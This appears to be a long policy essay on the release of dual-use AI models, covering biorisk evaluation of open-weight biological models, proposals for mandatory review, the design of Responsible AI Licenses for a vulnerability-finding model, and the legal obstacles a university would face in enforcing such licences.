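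The developers tested the model in the form they released. But anyone can retrain open weights, so it also matters how the model performs after someone has tried to restore the missing ability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well the smaller version of Evo 2, which has 7 billion parameters, understood viruses before and after further training on the kind of data its developers had excluded. The exclusion was only partly effective, and further training restored some of the missing ability.

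How much work it takes to restore a capability removed by filtering is probably more informative than whether someone can restore it at all. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) retrains filtered protein models on viral data and measures how much computing they need to catch up with unfiltered models of the same size.

Excluding data still seems worthwhile for a model like Evo 2, because casual users do not get the ability by default and anyone who wants it needs data and some expertise. It protects much less well against a well-equipped group.

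### How many biological tools are open

Evo 2 is unusual in having a safeguard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, surveyed 375 biological models and found safeguards in only 3% of them, or about 11. Many biological models, such as those that predict how a protein folds or classify cells, may not need safeguards, so the figure would be more useful if it covered only models with some realistic potential for harm.

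In their 2025 index of AI-enabled biological tools, RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced tools for capabilities that someone could misuse. They placed 13 of the tools (23%) in the highest-risk group, and eight of those 13 (61.5%) were fully open.

Eight is a small number of tools, so reclassifying one or two would change the percentage considerably. The ratings also depend on expert judgement, since nobody can responsibly test the worst outcomes. The index covers leading tools, so it cannot show what share of all biological software is risky. But it does suggest that developers have not generally held back the tools that worry experts most, and it is now too late to review those eight before release.

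### Should review before release be mandatory?

*AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science*, makes the best-known case for compulsory rules. It proposes that governments require evaluation of advanced biological models and, according to ScienceBlog, oversee the release of their weights. The rules would cover only the models most likely to contribute to a pandemic, and the article warns that trying to control a vast swath of AI research "would likely do more harm than good". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security similarly wants Congress to extend dual-use oversight to computational research and private companies.

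The main argument for this is that, as Trump and colleagues point out, none of the usual reviewers examines model weights. Universities could build on existing committees, since the 2026 policy already requires those that propose potentially risky pathogen research to have a review committee of at least five life scientists. The committee would need to add people who can test AI models, because a virologist cannot tell from a model's description what it will do after fine-tuning.

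Recent pathogen policy is a good argument for caution in regulating biological models. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain paused, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight of risky pathogen work, said the new policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. If officials have this much trouble defining a dangerous experiment, they could easily do worse with models, whose uses are harder to predict.

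A second objection is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. Making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so the government could focus on controlling those. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general AI models, biological data, specialised biological tools and DNA synthesis as separate places to intervene. The government has gone furthest on synthesis. By 13 July 2027, recipients of federal research money will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Screening puts little burden on researchers who only build models. But the requirement does not apply to buyers without federal money, and in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory.

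Screening DNA orders looks like the better first step, though the government could also review a small number of models. A reasonable rule would cover only models trained on data from viruses that infect people, or built to design such viruses. It would require testing before release, including after fine-tuning, and set a deadline for the reviewers' decision. Most university models would be exempt. The rule would also have to ensure that a laboratory did not lose its exemption from export controls while waiting for a decision.

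Congress would probably have to pass a law to make this work. If agencies put the rule only in their grant terms, it would bind a small NIH-funded laboratory but might not bind a privately funded institute with far more computing power.

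## Writing a licence that forbids harmful uses

Federal rules seldom stop a laboratory from releasing a model over the risk of misuse. A laboratory that wants to release a model but limit its use usually has to write the limits into the licence. The most common method is to use a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which includes a list of forbidden uses. The wording of the list matters even if no court ever enforces it, because careful companies will follow it and some harmless users will break it without noticing.

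### Where the idea came from

A group of researchers and lawyers founded the RAIL Initiative in 2019 to promote licences that forbid harmful uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) sets out the reasoning. Conferences and journals expect researchers to share code and models, but a developer who feared misuse had little choice except to release everything or hold it back, as OpenAI first did with its language model GPT-2. Ethical guidelines are not enforceable and legislation is slow, but a developer can write a licence immediately, and it is enforceable in principle.

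Some of the sample clauses forbid malicious uses, such as spreading propaganda. Others forbid uses that the model is bad at. For example, one clause would bar people from using a weather model outside the northeastern United States because its developers trained it only on data from there. The second kind is arguably more useful to honest users, who may not know a model's limits.

Contractor and colleagues write that licences "are only useful if they are enforced", and acknowledge that an independent developer may struggle to act against a large corporation. Violations can be hard to detect. They suggest that developers publish lists of violations and share free legal help, and they note that a developer who hosts a model can cut off a user. They expect much of the benefit to come from companies whose lawyers check every licence before engineers may use the software. That seems right, but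 a security laboratory worries most about other users.

### How a RAIL is built

RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* sets two tests. A licence is a RAIL if it restricts how people use the work, and if it makes anyone who passes on the work, or a version of it, impose at least the same restrictions. Letters after the name show what the restrictions cover:

- D is for data.
- A is for an application, including a hosted service.
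- M is for the model, meaning its weights.
- S is for source code.

The letters always go in that order, so a RAIL-MS covers a model and its source code. "Open" at the front means the work is free of charge and recipients may relicense it however they like, as long as they keep the restrictions. It does not mean the work is open source. A licence that allows only research can be a RAIL but not an OpenRAIL.

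For the flaw-finding model, the nearest ready-made licence is the OpenRAIL-M from BigCode, a research project that built models for writing software. The full text is in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*. It works as follows:

1. **Grant.** Each contributor gives users a free, permanent licence to its copyright and to any patents needed to use its contribution. Users may copy, alter, share and sell the model.
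2. **Forbidden uses.** An attachment lists 14 of them.
3. **Passing on the restrictions.** Users may share the model under another licence if it contains the same restrictions or similar ones that serve the same purpose. Sharing includes offering the model as a hosted service. The duty also covers new models made by transferring patterns from the original's output, so a company that trained a smaller model on the flaw-finder's patches would probably have to pass on the list too.
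4. **Termination.** The licence has no general termination clause. It makes obeying the list "a condition to the grants", which suggests that a user who breaks the list loses permission to use the model. It also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but a laboratory cannot do that to a file on someone else's computer.

Other licences are more explicit about termination. The sample licence from Contractor and colleagues lets the developer demand that a violator return or destroy every copy, and post a notice of the violation for a year.

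### Three clauses applied to the flaw-finding model

The most relevant BigCode clause forbids generating malware or "any other content to be used for the purpose of Harming electronic systems". A criminal who uses the model to write ransomware plainly breaks this clause, but a hospital that makes a test copy of its own software crash does not, because its purpose is repair. The clause is harder to apply to a security tester hired by a bank to break into its network. The tester may need working malware, which the clause arguably forbids whatever its purpose, since the words about purpose can be read as applying only to the "other content". The laboratory could add an exception for testing with the system owner's permission.

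The same clause may miss a spy who copies files without damaging the computer, since the licence defines harm in terms such as damage, pain and loss. A ban on unauthorised access would be clearer.

Another clause forbids uses that violate "any applicable national, federal, state, local or international law or regulation". Breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in the United States, so for most attackers the clause only adds a breach of licence to the crime. It does little to stop a foreign intelligence service whose country's law permits hacking.

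A third clause forbids making the model's output public "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the information and/or content is machine generated". It expressly covers code, so a volunteer who used the model to repair an open-source program and uploaded the patch without a label would break the licence. The laboratory built the model for such users, so it would do better to drop the clause or limit it to deception.

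### How many developers use these licences

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted behavioural use clauses by the end of 2023. In January 2024 they collected the licence labels on Hugging Face and found 174,163 repositories that had one. Of these, 41,700 (24.0%) used a Responsible AI License (RAIL), up from 209 (1%) in September 2022. RAILs ranked second by number of repositories, behind the permissive Apache licence, and fourth by downloads.

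These figures probably overstate how many developers decided to restrict their models. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a RAIL, and anyone who published an adapted version had to keep its restrictions. Image generators were the most common type of model under these licences.

McDuff and colleagues also sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. Nearly all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The licence for the language model BLOOM had no clause on malware, so a security laboratory that copied it would leave out the ban the laboratory most needs. One of the four developers the researchers interviewed said the team lacked both the expertise and the resources to adapt a licence.

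*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger count, covering 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Licences with use restrictions accounted for 12.1% and open-source licences for 61.5%. If these are shares of the licensed models, as they seem to be, roughly 79,000 models had restrictions. That is nearly twice the number in January 2024 but only half the share. The later study also counted company licences such as Meta's for its Llama models, so the share of RAILs in the narrower sense probably fell further.

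The same study examined licences made with a generator that McDuff and colleagues put online in March 2024, with 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. By May 2025 people had used it to make 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code. Research-only licences were the most popular type. The most common clauses dealt with deception, breaking the law and malware, and the least common with activities that risk death or injury. The compulsory clauses appear in every licence, so their rank is weak evidence of how much users wanted them. About half the users changed the standard set of clauses.

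There appears to be no comparable count of RAILs for 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that, measured by downloads, licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing ones that allow any use. The share of all models with such policies can still fall, because a few heavily downloaded company models can outweigh thousands of obscure ones. One company can therefore shift the trend. Google released the weights of Gemma 2 with a prohibited-use policy, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), but a licence table in *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists a Gemma 4 model under plain Apache 2.0. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found that more than a third of the models and other items it studied declared no licence.

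### Four research groups and their choices

BigScience, an international collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face, released the BLOOM language model in 2022 and wrote its licence with the RAIL Initiative. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a member posting as yjernite described the licence as the product of several conversations about how to combine openness with responsibility. BigScience kept standard open-source terms for the code and put the restrictions only on the model. A researcher who works on hiding messages in ordinary text soon objected that the rule on labelling machine-written text affected that whole field. No technology transfer office appears to have taken part. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022) lists the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", which leaves it unclear who would act against a violator.

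In March 2023 Stanford researchers built Alpaca for less than $600 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. They gave three reasons for limiting Alpaca to academic research: Meta's licence for LLaMA was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to build competing models, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures. The first two reasons were other companies' terms, so Stanford had limited freedom to set its own. The team took down its public demo within about a week, citing hosting costs and weak content filters, but left the data and code online. There is no public sign that Stanford's licensing office had a role.

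Legal, ethics and research staff at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, wrote a family of licences called ImpACT. Ai2 rated each release as low, medium or high risk, and the rating determined whether users could share the release. Users who broke the restrictions had 30 days to fix the violation before Ai2 could end their licence and name them publicly. In August 2023 Ai2 released Dolma, a collection of text for training language models, and rated it medium risk. The Decoder reported that users had to give contact details and agree to terms. They could not share the data, and any model they trained on it had to carry the restrictions.

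The institute dropped these terms for Dolma eight months later. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers were using the data in unexpected ways, such as working out what closed models had been trained on, and needed more flexibility. The new licence requires only attribution. *OLMo* (2024) shows that the OLMo code and weights were under Apache 2.0 from the start, in February, two months before the change to Dolma. This suggests that the change did not enable the institute to release its OLMo models under that licence, although McDuff and colleagues write that it did. The institute had planned to use ImpACT for the OLMo project, but in the end restricted only the data. It has no university technology transfer office to consult.

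The University of Washington's Baker Lab released RFdiffusion, a protein-design model, in March 2023. Baker Lab's *RFdiffusion now free and open source* (2023) explains that the lab wanted to help researchers everywhere and meet heavy demand for the code. A copy of the University of Washington's *RFdiffusion / LICENSE* (2023) is an ordinary BSD licence, which permits any use, although the announcement calls the terms a "governed license", which sounds restrictive. The announcement does not name the person who chose the licence.

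UW CoMotion, the university's technology transfer office, probably influenced that choice through its general rules. Under its *Releasing software under open source licenses*, developers may choose a free open-source licence unless CoMotion already manages the software or a related patent. CoMotion recommends BSD. It prohibits Apache, GPLv3 and other licences that grant patent rights, because granting those rights could affect researchers elsewhere in the university.

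The BigCode licence also grants patent rights, so CoMotion's rule appears to prohibit it. A Washington laboratory could release the flaw-finding model under BSD, which allows its use in attacks, but would need to remove the patent grant or get an exception before using the BigCode licence, which forbids attacks. UC Davis' *Open Source Commitment* is a little more flexible and allows distribution of code under Apache 2.0 or GPL 3.0 with advance approval.

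A TTO can hold back part of a system when it has a commercial reason. In 2025 the Baker Lab released a version of RFdiffusion that designs antibodies under the permissive MIT licence. The university licensed the training code exclusively to Xaira Therapeutics, which several of the developers had co-founded, according to the lab's *Designing antibodies with RFdiffusion* (2025). CoMotion negotiates the university's paid licences, so it presumably handled this one. Releasing a tool but withholding its training code could also serve safety, but nothing in the announcement suggests that safety was the reason here.

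### The open-source objection

Advocates of open source object to RAILs because they believe users should be free to run software for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. The standard definition of open source excludes these licences for the same reason. Vague bans also create work for honest users. The licence for the JSON data format, for example, required people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues point out that most people can convince themselves that they are not doing evil.

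In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who drafts software licences, points out that some people do not read terms or care about them, and that a lawsuit may win little more than a promise to stop. He concedes that imperfect terms can still be worthwhile, but asks what developers expect this licence to achieve.

Supporters of these licences reply that openness does not by itself reduce the harm from careless or malicious use. They made this argument in *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, a proposed Open Source Initiative panel session. McDuff and colleagues add that they want restrictions to be optional.

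The objection is strongest against long general lists like BigCode's, under which a volunteer can violate the licence by submitting an unlabelled patch, and weaker against a short ban that few legitimate users would break, such as one on unauthorised access to computers. Supporters have yet to show that the bans prevent much misuse. Their 2025 study found that tools for tracking whether users obey these licences are "severely lacking".

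### Choosing among the four types

| Licence | What speaks for it | Main weakness for the flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, BSD, Apache) | Companies and volunteers can adopt the model with little legal review | Allows attacks |
| Non-commercial | Companies must come to the university, which may earn income | Keeps out security companies but perhaps not a foreign spy agency |
| Use-restricted (RAIL) | Tells users what is forbidden and gives the university grounds to act | Depends largely on users' honesty |
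| Gated | The laboratory can refuse a user | Needs staff, may bring in export controls, and fails if one recipient leaks the file |

A non-commercial licence is the easiest kind to mistake for a safety measure. It is useful when a university wants to sell licences later, and the University of Washington's version lets companies use software in their research. But a non-commercial licence can restrict a company that protects hospitals while allowing use by an intelligence service, which has no commercial purpose.

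Gating gives the laboratory the most control of the four, though far less than hosted access does. The University of Washington already does some vetting for another set of protein tools. UW CoMotion's *RosettaDL* says that requests from China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria need additional review, which can add a month. Leaks are a problem. Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week.

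The laboratory also has to check the licences of any code it built on. The GPLv3, a common open-source licence, requires developers to pass on the freedoms they received without adding restrictions. Contractor and colleagues conclude that a RAIL cannot apply to code received under the GPLv3, whereas Apache 2.0 allows new terms on modified versions. If the laboratory adapted a GPLv3 testing tool to confirm each crash, it could not forbid people from using that tool in attacks. It could probably still restrict the weights, which are a separate work.

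Some funders do not allow use restrictions on code. DARPA's contest required open-source release, and NASA's *Open Source Software Policy* accepts only permissive licences for software from its Earth science awards. NASA exempts software that researchers cannot release because of export controls or a security concern, but that exemption is a stronger basis for withholding the software than for releasing it with a list of forbidden uses. A program officer can grant a variance. NASA's *SMD Science Information Policy (SPD-41a)*, updated in March 2026, says the agency expects variances to be rare but is putting support for researchers ahead of penalties.

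An older Department of Energy policy, *OSS License Release of Software Developed with ASC and OASCR Funding*, requires the department's laboratories to get headquarters' approval for any restrictive licence on software from two of its computing programmes. The accepted grounds are extraordinary commercial circumstances, export control, classification and contractual duties. A laboratory that feared misuse of a tool not subject to export control would have no obvious ground to cite.

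The best way around this conflict is usually to license the parts separately, as BigScience did. The flaw-finding laboratory could release its code under BSD, which would satisfy both NASA and CoMotion, and apply a RAIL only to the weights. NASA defines software as computer programs and does not mention weights, so the laboratory should ask the program officer before treating the weights as exempt. It should also shorten BigCode's list, add the exception for authorised testing, and agree on the patent grant with its TTO. If its tests show that the model can write working attacks, a RAIL is too weak a safeguard, and the laboratory should offer hosted access or keep the weights private.

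## Can a ban on harmful uses be enforced?

If the flaw-finding laboratory's licence forbids attacks, the university has to enforce that ban itself. To stop a violator through the courts, it needs a legal right in what it released, terms that bind the violator, and a way to learn of the violation. It also has to be willing to sue, in a court that has jurisdiction over the violator and can order a useful remedy.

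### Whether copyright protects weights

Free software licences depend on copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, and the licence gives permission on certain terms. If nobody owns a copyright in a file of weights, people can copy it without permission, so withdrawing the licence has little effect.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect model weights in most cases, mainly because US copyright covers only works by human authors. A federal appeals court confirmed this rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its author. The Copyright Office also applies the rule to people who type prompts into an image generator. It compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the machine decides how to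 carry them out. Training a model looks similar, because researchers choose the data and the method but an algorithm sets the weights.

A second argument against copyright protection for model weights is that copyright excludes processes and methods of operation. Weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, however much work went into them.

The best counterargument is an analogy to ordinary software. A compiler automatically turns a programmer's source code into object code, a string of ones and zeros that few people can read, and courts have treated copying object code as infringement since the early 1980s. People who download a model also copy the whole file exactly. A university could argue that its researchers expressed themselves by choosing the training examples and designing the training process, and that the computer did the rest. This argument is stronger for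 a small model trained on examples that the researchers wrote or picked by hand than for one trained on most of the internet.

Henderson and Lemley reply that object code derives from something a person wrote, while weights do not reflect human authorship in the same way. That seems right for most models, since retraining produces different weights. But no US court appears to have ruled on whether weights can be copyrighted, and a judge who disliked leaving them unprotected could find enough human choice in a carefully curated model.

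Other routes to copyright in the weights look weaker:

- A laboratory could claim its training data as an original compilation. US law protects a creative selection but not the facts in it, and the model is unlikely to count as a copy of the selection.
- It could argue that the model has memorised text the laboratory owns. A German court found in 2025 that memorised song lyrics in OpenAI's models infringed copyright, according to eWeek's *German Court Ruling Could Change AI's Tune*. That ruling helped the owners of the lyrics, though, and a laboratory could use the same argument only for material it had written itself.
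- In Europe, a separate right protects investment in a database even if it has no author. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could cover weights. However, it generally belongs only to European makers, so an American university would need a European partner that owned the model.

Copyright is more likely to protect the code that runs the model than the weights, because people wrote the code. But a user can often run the weights with other software, and the laboratory may already have released its code under a permissive licence to satisfy its funder or technology transfer office. If so, it has given up its best copyright claim against a user who violates the ban.

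### Conditions and promises

Even if the copyright is valid, misuse might not infringe it. The terms of a copyright licence can be conditions or promises. A condition limits the permission to copy, so a user who breaks it is copying without permission, which is infringement. A promise, which lawyers call a covenant, is a separate duty. A user who breaks one still has permission to copy, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

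The leading case on free software is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen wrote a program for programming the chips in model trains. He released it under the Artistic License, which required anyone who distributed a modified version to credit the original and document the changes. According to TechWeb's *Open Source Copyrights Legally Enforceable, Appeals Court Rules*, he sued Matthew Katzer and Katzer's company in 2006 for using the program in a commercial product without doing either. The Federal Circuit held that these terms were conditions, partly because the licence gave permission "provided that" users obeyed them. Jacobsen could therefore sue for copyright infringement, even though he had charged nothing for the program.

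The BigCode licence borrows this approach by calling compliance with its list of forbidden uses a condition, but that label may not be enough to make a breach copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered a ban on automated players in the online game *World of Warcraft*. It held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The ban on automated players had no such connection, so it was only a contractual promise. The court worried that copyright owners could otherwise turn any conduct they disliked into infringement.

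A ban on using the model to break into hospitals looks much more like Blizzard's ban than like Jacobsen's duty to give credit, because an attacker and a defender copy the model in the same way and differ only in what they do with it. The licence's duty to pass on the restrictions is easier to defend as a condition, because it governs distribution. If copyright protects the weights at all, the university might therefore win a copyright claim against a company that reposted them without the ban, but lose one against a company that used them in an attack.

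### Contract claims and federal preemption

That leaves contract law, which does not require a copyright but has other limits. The Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about when a contract does this:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that came in a software box and limited commercial use of a telephone directory. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Several other circuits follow this approach.
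- In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had broken its terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its claim was essentially about copying.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that the social network X could not use its terms to stop a company from copying public posts that X did not own. The judge distinguished mass terms of this sort from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties.

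The Sixth Circuit has held that copyright preemption extends to material that copyright does not protect, so a university might not avoid preemption by arguing that the weights have no copyright. If preemption covered only protected material, a contract could restore control over material that Congress had deliberately left free.

A ban on attacks should be easier to enforce under these cases than most licence terms. Many courts ask whether the contract claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley suggest that a court could see a ban on creating malicious code as protecting public safety rather than controlling copying. They are more doubtful about bans on competing with the developer, and some courts might also reject non-commercial terms.

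Presenting the ban as a rule about conduct therefore makes it more likely to avoid preemption, but makes a violation less likely to count as copyright infringement. For the flaw-finding model, breach of contract is probably the better claim.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Most US courts will enforce terms that users had reasonable notice of, and a page that makes people click "I agree" before downloading should be enough. Meta and Stability AI use such pages for their official releases. Anyone who downloads the file can then repost it with the terms changed or missing, and the next person to download it has not agreed to the original terms. The university might be able to sue the person who reposted the file, but the lawsuit would not bind everyone else who has a copy.

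Gated release avoids much of this trouble because vetted users sign an agreement. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a suit over a signed agreement. Fastcase licensed its legal data to another company, Alexi, and later accused it of using the data in ways the agreement did not allow. Alexi denied this and refused to stop, so Fastcase ended the licence and sued. Fastcase knew who had its data and what the parties had signed, and it had a business to protect. A university that posts weights for anyone to download may have none of these advantages.

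### Recent rulings on open-source licences

Courts have become fairly willing to let open-source contract claims go ahead. In 2017 a federal court in California refused to dismiss a claim that the company Hancom had broken the GNU General Public License. Davis+Gilbert's *Breach Of Contract Claims Allowed For Alleged Open Source License Violations* (2017) warns businesses not to rely on the argument that copyright law preempts such claims. In a later case, programmers claimed that the developers of AI coding tools had ignored the licences on software used for training. The court let their contract claims proceed but dismissed their request for punitive damages and their unjust enrichment claim for the developers' profits, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*.

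The most important recent dispute is between the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes free software, and the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy bought a Vizio smart television in 2018 and found software in it under the GPL, which requires companies that distribute such software to offer its source code. The Conservancy asked for the code, was dissatisfied with what it received, and sued in 2021 as a customer under contract law. The Conservancy says a federal court rejected Vizio's preemption argument before the case returned to state court, where Vizio could raise it again. In December 2023, the state judge refused to end the case in Vizio's favour.

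Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains two more rulings that followed. In December 2025 the judge held that version 2 of the GPL requires companies to share code, but does not require them to let customers install modified versions on the same device. In February 2026 the judge ruled that a trial must settle whether a buyer can demand the code at all. The answer depends partly on disputed evidence about what the licence means, and partly on whether Vizio made a separate promise through a menu on the television. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gave the jury trial date as 10 August 2026. No verdict appears to be public.

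If the Conservancy wins, people other than a licence's owner may be able to enforce it. For example, a hospital might sue a company that had attacked it with the flaw-finding model, arguing that the university wrote the ban partly for the hospital's benefit. The hospital would have to show that the licence gave it the right to enforce the ban, which would be difficult unless the text granted that right clearly. The claim would also add little, because the hospital could already sue the company under computer crime law.

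The Software Freedom Conservancy's suit against Vizio is only a rough guide to how courts would treat a Responsible AI License (RAIL). The Conservancy wants Vizio to hand over source code, and a judge can tell whether Vizio has done so. A university suing over misuse would be asking a judge to police how someone uses a model in private.

### Finding a violation

Licence terms often disappear as people build on a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They excluded programs that didn't run the model, such as those that only mentioned it in a comment, which left 6,999 models in 136,375 projects.

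In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, the application's developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Licences written for machine learning are the category for terms that restrict particular uses. Only 0.4% of the links from models under these licences led to a project with a licence of the same kind, compared with 6.7% for non-commercial licences.

Licence terms also weaken while models are still on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of models in which one developer adapts another's work. When developers changed the licence, they tended to move from restrictive terms, such as OpenRAIL or the company licences for Llama and Gemma, to permissive or standard open-source ones.

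Jewitt and colleagues call the 35.5% violations, which is probably too strong. A program can be under the MIT licence while the model it downloads stays under its own terms. Many machine-learning licences allow this if the developer includes the original restrictions, and a program that only downloads weights from Hugging Face may not be distributing the model at all. The study is better evidence that users of these applications are unlikely to see the ban, and it does not measure how many of them did something it forbids.

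Finding forbidden conduct is much harder than finding a missing licence file. In their 2025 paper on tracking, McDuff and colleagues explain that developers of open-source software rely on automated scans, manual code reviews and community reports. A scan may show that a company uses a model, but not what the company does with it. McDuff and colleagues propose better channels for public complaints, as well as fingerprints and watermarks. A fingerprint is a hidden response that the developer trains into a model, so that a secret prompt reveals whether a product contains the model. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's output.

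Neither fingerprints nor watermarks would help much with the flaw-finding model. The laboratory could test a suspicious commercial service for a fingerprint, but it could not send prompts to a copy on an attacker's own computer. A watermark would have to survive while the attacker turned the model's output into a working exploit. The hospital's investigators might recover the attack's code but still not learn which model had found the flaw. The laboratory would have the best chance of detecting a prohibited use if an employee reported the company or the company advertised what it was doing.

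### Reaching a violator, and what a court could order

A US company has an address and assets, so a court can order it to stop and fine it if it refuses. A ban is harder to enforce against an anonymous user abroad. The university could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make a hosting site hand over account records, but the site might have only a false name and a foreign internet address. Even with a real name, the university would need a foreign court to enforce the judgment. If the user worked for a foreign government, sovereign immunity could end the case.

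The university would also have trouble proving its own loss. Contract damages normally compensate the party that sues, and a university that gave its model away has lost no sale. Most of the harm from an attack falls on the victim. The licence could set a fixed sum for each violation, which might help, but courts refuse to enforce one that looks like a penalty instead of a reasonable estimate of loss.

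Copyright offers better remedies because a court can award statutory damages for each work without proof of loss, if the owner registered the work in time. The university would have to register before suing anyway, and the Copyright Office could refuse on the ground that the weights have no human author. A laboratory that plans to rely on copyright would do well to apply before it releases the model, when it could still act on a refusal.

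The university would most want a court order to stop the harmful use. To get one before trial, it would have to show that it was likely to suffer harm that money could not repair. Jacobsen failed to show this after winning his appeal, because he had no evidence of actual harm, and the case later settled. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* reports that music publishers had the same difficulty when they tried to stop Anthropic from training its models on their lyrics. The court was not persuaded by their evidence of damage to their reputations or licensing income. A university could argue that an attack with its model would damage its reputation, but it would also need evidence, and an order issued after the attack would come too late to help the hospital.

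Other laws do not fill the gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, protects a hospital when someone breaks into its computers, but it does not help a university enforce a licence, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that misusing access one already has is not enough to violate the Act. Henderson and Lemley think that fine-tuning away a downloaded model's refusals would not violate it either, since the developer has handed over the whole file. The law against breaking digital locks is no more promising, because open weights have no lock. The laboratory would have a much better claim if it offered only hosted access and someone got in with a stolen password.

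### Whether a university would sue

Universities go to court when enough money is at stake. Carnegie Mellon sued the chip company Marvell over patents on reading data from hard disks and settled in 2016 for $750 million. A suit over misuse of a free model could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and recover almost nothing. The technology transfer office would have to pay for it from licensing income, which is very small at many universities, or ask the administration for the money. A law school clinic or a firm might take a case of shocking misuse for free, but the university would be unwise to count on that.

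State universities have further reasons to hesitate before suing. The Constitution generally protects them from damages suits in federal court, and the Supreme Court applied this protection to copyright in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020). In a 2003 case brought by the University of New Mexico, the Federal Circuit held that a state university loses its immunity to counterclaims from the same dispute when it sues. A company accused of misusing the flaw-finding model might counterclaim that the laboratory had trained the model on the company's code without permission. In some states the attorney general also has to approve the suit or bring it. Their immunity could also protect state universities that broke another laboratory's licence.

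A win could also cause problems for universities, because their researchers often copy public websites for studies and sometimes break the sites' terms. A ruling that such terms are enforceable against anyone would make this research harder. Henderson and Lemley see a similar conflict for AI companies, which train on other people's material and would rather not strengthen the contracts that forbid it.

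This may partly explain why there is so little record of enforcement. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a responsible-use term, even though people were openly using image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without consent. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that courts had not tested these clauses. No suit based on a RAIL clause appears to have become public since then. The lack of public suits is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to enforce one, because warning letters and settlements are usually private.

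A few models have been taken down. Meta asked GitHub in March 2023 to remove unofficial copies of its LLaMA model on copyright grounds, but gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes two removals by Hugging Face of models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, one of them called "XiJinPing Singing". In their public explanation, the site's staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. This is the nearest known example of a RAIL being enforced, but it is unclear whether the licence was a RAIL. Hugging Face had listed only 10 government and industry takedown requests of any kind by November 2023.

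### Estimates for two violators

Suppose an American security company clicks "I agree", downloads the flaw-finding model and uses it to break into computers without permission. An anonymous user abroad also breaks into computers, using the same weights from a copy that somebody reposted without the licence. The percentages in the table below are illustrative guesses, and each one assumes that everything above it has turned out in the university's favour.

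| What the university needs | US company | Anonymous foreign user |
|---|---|---|
| A copyright or contract right that a court accepts | 60% | 60% |
| Terms that bind this user | 80% | 20% |
| Knowledge of the violation | 30% | 5% |
| A violator the court can reach | 95% | 5% |
| A useful remedy | 50% | 20% |
| A decision to sue | 20% | 20% |
| All six | About 1.4% | About 0.001% |

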